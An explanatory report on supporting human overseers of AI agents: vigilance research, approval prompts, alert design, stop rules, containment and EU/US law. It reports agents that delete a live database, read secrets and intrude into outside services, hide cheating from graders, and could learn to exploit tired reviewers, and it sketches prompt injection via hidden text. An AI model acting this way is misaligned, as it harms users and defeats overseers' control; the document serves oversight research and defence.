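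*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Only showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. Inserting known cases might still be useful where a second reader is too expensive.

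Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed that this is practical, although it measured people's performance without trying to improve it.

Answering test prompts seems to take little time. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, adding 11 test prompts would make about 10% of the total worth refusing. The test prompts would take about six minutes a day at 33 seconds each, the median time with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested.

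Monitoring overseers also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews, and that people may learn to score well without doing the job better. Staff may also mistake a real attack for a test, so the software should reveal each test as soon as the person has answered.

### Practising the task and meeting failures

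Periods of manual work can restore some of the attention that automation removes. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while a computer monitored the engine gauges. Everyone was poor at catching the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated.

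Giving the task back only to people who had been missing failures worked as well as giving it back to everyone. An employer could therefore limit the manual periods to those who need them, though it would have to measure people's performance to identify them.

Watching the gauges by hand gave people practice at reading the same gauges that later revealed the failures. The benefits of manual work may transfer less well to overseeing AI agents. Someone who writes their own cover letters every Friday will keep a sense of what a good letter looks like, which might help them notice a stray German word, but it won't make them better at suspecting hidden white text on a web page. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted work for a different reason: an organisation may otherwise end up with nobody who understands the task well enough to oversee it.

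Training can also expose people to failures. In the spacecraft simulation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants received wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the readings they needed, though not all of them. With 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that failure training increases checking than that it stops people from following bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that it has the second effect when they reviewed the field two years later.

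Training people on failures could also make them more suspicious of sound work. After a lesson, one radiologist in the mammogram study caught more altered images but also doubted more real ones. A course on compromised agents should therefore include plenty of sound work and score people on accepting it as well as on catching compromised work. HAT-Lab, which its creators propose as a training tool, would need tasks without attacks to be used this way.

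### Helping people interpret what they see

Most alerts look the same whether a real problem is very likely or only possible. A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows how likely it is. *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alerts while people did a second task. With graded alerts, people trusted the system more, followed its alerts more often and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. With ordinary alerts, checking the data improved their response to alerts but hurt the other task, presumably because they checked too many of them.

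Suppose a security team's detector raises 1,009 alerts, of which 9.5 are real on average, as in the earlier example. If it grades 60 of them as serious, including eight of the real ones, a responder who opens a serious alert has about a 13% chance of finding an attack, compared with under 1% for an alert picked at random. The other alerts stay visible, which is an advantage over software that discards them. But hardly anyone will open them, so attackers have a strong reason to aim for a low grade.

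Evidence that people can check quickly also helps. Under the earlier rule, whether a check is worth making depends on how much effort it takes and how likely it is to reveal a problem, and good evidence improves both. Providing such evidence is one of the few measures researchers have tested on people who approve an agent's actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the agent's history and a plain statement of the consequence more than halved approvals of harmful requests, but it doubled the time people took.

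An AI system can also make people think before it shows them its answer. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. People in these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't.

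Making people wait may do little on its own, because a delay gives them time to think but no new information. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews evidence that a forced delay doesn't eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets in visual searches. Delaying the unsafe button on browser warnings also had only a small effect.

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A tired office worker could struggle to answer that. "Did you ask for this supplier's bank details to change?" is easier, because the user already knows the answer. Any question will lose its effect if it appears 50 times a day, so designers would have to reserve such questions for the few decisions that matter.

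### Asking about fewer actions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. An agent could then edit a draft freely but would have to ask before sending it. Reversibility is a good basis for choosing these points because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. For example, a payment is hard to recover whether a user, a model acting in error or a criminal started it.

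The document also suggests relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is sensible when the concern is ordinary mistakes, but a clean record is weak evidence that the agent will withstand an attack, and giving it more freedom makes it a better target.

Wang and colleagues point to a research system called RTBAS that asks users for confirmation only when an agent's action seems risky. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. If users approve these requests out of habit, much of that protection disappears.

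They also cite a model that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but guessing "approve" every time would be correct for 97% of Claude Code's everyday prompts. A model that predicts what people approve will also learn to approve dangerous commands, because people approve those too.

Permissions also tend to grow. Each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent may do something more, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. They describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. The agent's settings had given it write access to live systems during a development task. Removing the access that the task didn't need would have prevented the deletion, without anyone having to recognise a dangerous request.

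Reviewing related actions in a batch also interrupts people less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can see how they fit together. This might help in cases like the auditor's report, where the danger lay in the sequence of actions, but it doesn't help when an action can't be undone.

Research on visual search suggests asking reviewers which action is most suspicious, rather than whether any action is. When people had to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there, they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But the effect returned when they were then asked whether the chosen item was a target. A reviewer might likewise pick the most suspicious of an agent's 50 actions and still decide that it was fine. It could be better to have someone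 else investigate the action the reviewer picks.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

OpenAI's staff had to decide during a working day in June whether an alert justified stopping an expensive test. With a written rule, staff can make much of that decision beforehand, when nobody is in a hurry and the test isn't half finished. Airlines have such a rule for the "pull up" warning, which pilots respond to before they question it.

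Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to draw up a decision tree for each AI system. The tree should record what they can isolate without breaking the rest of the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) points out that responders who can't see how far a problem extends may suspend everything. A company that has already worked out how to cut off one agent's credentials has a less disruptive option.

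A useful rule is based on something a person can observe. Under a rule like "Stop if the agent seems compromised", the responder still has to work out whether the agent is compromised. A rule like "Stop if the agent creates an account or reaches an address outside its list of allowed addresses, and don't restart until someone has explained why" would have applied to OpenAI's agents in May and again in early July. The drawback is that it would also stop some agents that had a good reason for doing these things.

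The person who applies the rule needs the authority to do so and assurance that a mistaken stop won't damage their career. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating oversight from the job that benefits from the output, and dropping productivity targets that penalise careful review. For example, a developer who must finish a feature by Friday has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes. These ideas are persuasive, but they don't come with an experiment measuring how many more dangerous actions people would stop.

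Rehearsal addresses failures of communication between people. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to practise handling an AI security incident. According to SecurityWeek, they tested their procedures and looked for ways to share information. The account includes no measure of whether they later responded better to a real incident. A useful drill would recreate the weakness seen at OpenAI over the summer by giving one team a sign that means little until it is combined with what another team already knows.

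### Containing the system while someone investigates

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. Under these practices, an organisation should automatically shut down an agent that misbehaves, pause similar agents, and keep tamper-resistant logs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It should not restart until it has checked that its monitors and shutdown controls work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident.

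Making this automatic allows a faster response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents kept reading stored secrets for hours after the alert, and an automatic pause would have prevented at least some of that.

The main drawback of pausing agents when a monitor flags them is false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock and its monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 agent-hours, or 24 a day. If each alarm pauses one agent for 30 minutes while someone investigates, the company loses 12 of its 24,000 daily agent-hours, or 0.05%. It also loses 12 hours of staff time a day, equivalent to one and a half full-time jobs. If each alarm also pauses 100 similar agents, the lost agent time rises to about 5%, and managers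 will soon want a less sensitive monitor. An attacker who learns what triggers the pause can also use it to disrupt the business.

The agencies' advice on investigation fits the research on independent evidence. Investigators should confirm important facts with people and with AI models from outside the misbehaving model's family. They should also treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

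The new practices use a narrower category than an AI security event: a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its limits. (Official US documents now call AI "super intelligence", so the full term is "SI control incident".) The document treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so prompt injection doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful afterwards, when someone has to fix the cause. During the event, a responder can rarely tell which kind it is, and should probably pause the agent in either case.

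### Support people, or hand the checks to machines?

Mitchell and colleagues bring many of these measures together in a programme for supporting overseers. It treats people's attention as something that developers and employers have to design systems around. The proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Recording a view before seeing the agent's; choosing whether to see its answer at all |
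| Better-designed decisions | Limits on what an agent may do alone; review in batches; automatic checks first |
| Monitoring of oversight | Planted errors; signs that reviews are getting faster while approvals stay the same |
| Training | Unassisted work; practice in judging output; learning to recognise one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Roles | Relevant expertise; separation from those who benefit; rewards for careful review |

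Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the overseer is too tired to notice a problem, whereas a question on the screen does not.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could get worse. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, the system may learn to write more of them, which would make users even less careful. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and have no experiment showing that it happens. To detect it, they suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires.

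The contrary view is that people should stop doing routine checks, because the job suits them badly and breaks and reminders only keep them in it. The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's comparison, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues' own argument that oversight wears people out also supports it, because the simplest way to protect overseers' attention is to demand less of it.

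Mitchell and colleagues reply to three versions of this objection. The first is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the plan is still running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but explanations can be wrong, and no screen design can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of the right skills. The third is that well-trained systems will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that any system flexible enough to serve people who want different things will sometimes fail.

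The two sides are closer than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks in their proposals, and Wang and colleagues also want models to filter requests before people see them. They differ mainly over what should happen when the machine departs from what the user intended. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for ambiguities in a request before the agent starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. They cite research in which letting agents ask questions improved success on underspecified coding tasks by up to 74%. The research measured whether the agents finished the tasks, and it would be useful to know whether the same questions also prevent unauthorised actions.

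Even if a classifier does the routine checks, somebody has to find out when it fails. Experts would use their time better by sampling its decisions, planting test cases and comparing its record with independent logs than by approving another 100 prompts.

Many of these measures still need testing on the people who would use them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, and that work on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. For each measure, the table compares the source of the main evidence with what is known about agents.

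| Measure | Main evidence | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted threats | Students searching for letters | Anthropic planted commands to measure people, not to improve them |
| Manual periods | Flight simulation | Recommended by analogy |
| Failure training | Spacecraft simulation | HAT-Lab recorded intentions, with no later test |
| Graded alerts | Laboratory alarm tasks | HAT-Lab compared kinds of warning, but not grades |
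| Quick evidence | Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts | The same experiment, with 80 volunteers |
| Thinking before seeing the answer | Meal choices with AI suggestions | Recommended by analogy |
| Fewer requests | A modelling study | Classifiers tested, but not people's answers to the requests that remain |
| Automatic containment | Incidents and voluntary guidance | OpenAI's replay of its own July incident |

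### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The hiring assistant that can be misled by hidden text in a CV would probably qualify, but an assistant that summarises an office worker's email normally would not.

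Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, decide to ignore that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

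Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These logs could help trace an odd result to a document planted weeks earlier. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

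These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The law requires overseers to have authority as well as vigilance, which matches the research. Its approach to awareness is weaker, because deployers can easily teach staff what automation bias is, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. To help overseers resist the bias, providers would do better to show them evidence from outside the model.

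### Reporting in California and New York

A formal report to a government body can warn other organisations about a problem they haven't noticed. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such reports from the continual exchange of safety information between companies, researchers and governments.

California and New York require reports from developers of the most powerful models, not from the businesses that use them. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours after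 the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: someone steals or alters a model and this causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm; a developer loses control of a model that then kills or injures someone; or a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach.

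A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably have to fit the last description. Lawyers could argue at length about whether agents that hid their cheating from automated graders had deceived their developer in that sense. Many events that a responder sees early, such as an agent's first visit to a forbidden address, would fall below the threshold.

The October guidance fills part of this gap by asking organisations to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to voluntarily share near-misses with the government. National Law Review points out that voluntary practices can become the standard courts and insurers use to judge whether a company acted reasonably.

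### Can a person meet these duties?

The experiments give little reason to expect that people who understand a system's limits and can press a stop button will usually detect an attack. In HAT-Lab, people who had seen a disclaimer noticed something odd in 8.6% of attacks, and an interrupting alert raised this only to 25.0%. If two reviewers each had an independent 25% chance of noticing an attack, at least one of them would notice it 44% of the time. Adding a second reviewer would probably help less than that in practice, because the radiologists who read the same altered scans were far from independent.

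Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't require overseers to catch everything. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much detection effective oversight involves. On present evidence, it would be hard to argue that a system meets the standard against attacks if it relies on a disclaimer and an attentive employee.

An organisation has a better chance than any one of its employees, provided that people report what they see. Suppose attackers compromise 12 tasks in a company during a year, and treat the HAT-Lab rates as independent chances:

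P(at least one noticed) = 1 − (1 − h)¹²

Here h is the chance of noticing a single attack.

| | Someone notices something odd | Someone describes the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer only | 66% | 28% |
| Interrupting alert | 97% | 90% |

Both rows are optimistic, because HAT-Lab's participants answered questions about each task and busy employees usually don't. But one good report could lead the company to search its logs and find the other 11 attacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from correcting individual outputs in real time. Systemic oversight depends on people having an easy way to report strange results and someone else having time to investigate them.

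The reporting deadlines also depend on someone noticing the incident, because in both states the time allowed runs only from when the developer knows about it. Such a deadline would not have shortened the two months that passed before OpenAI learned that its model had intruded into an Australian health-statistics service.
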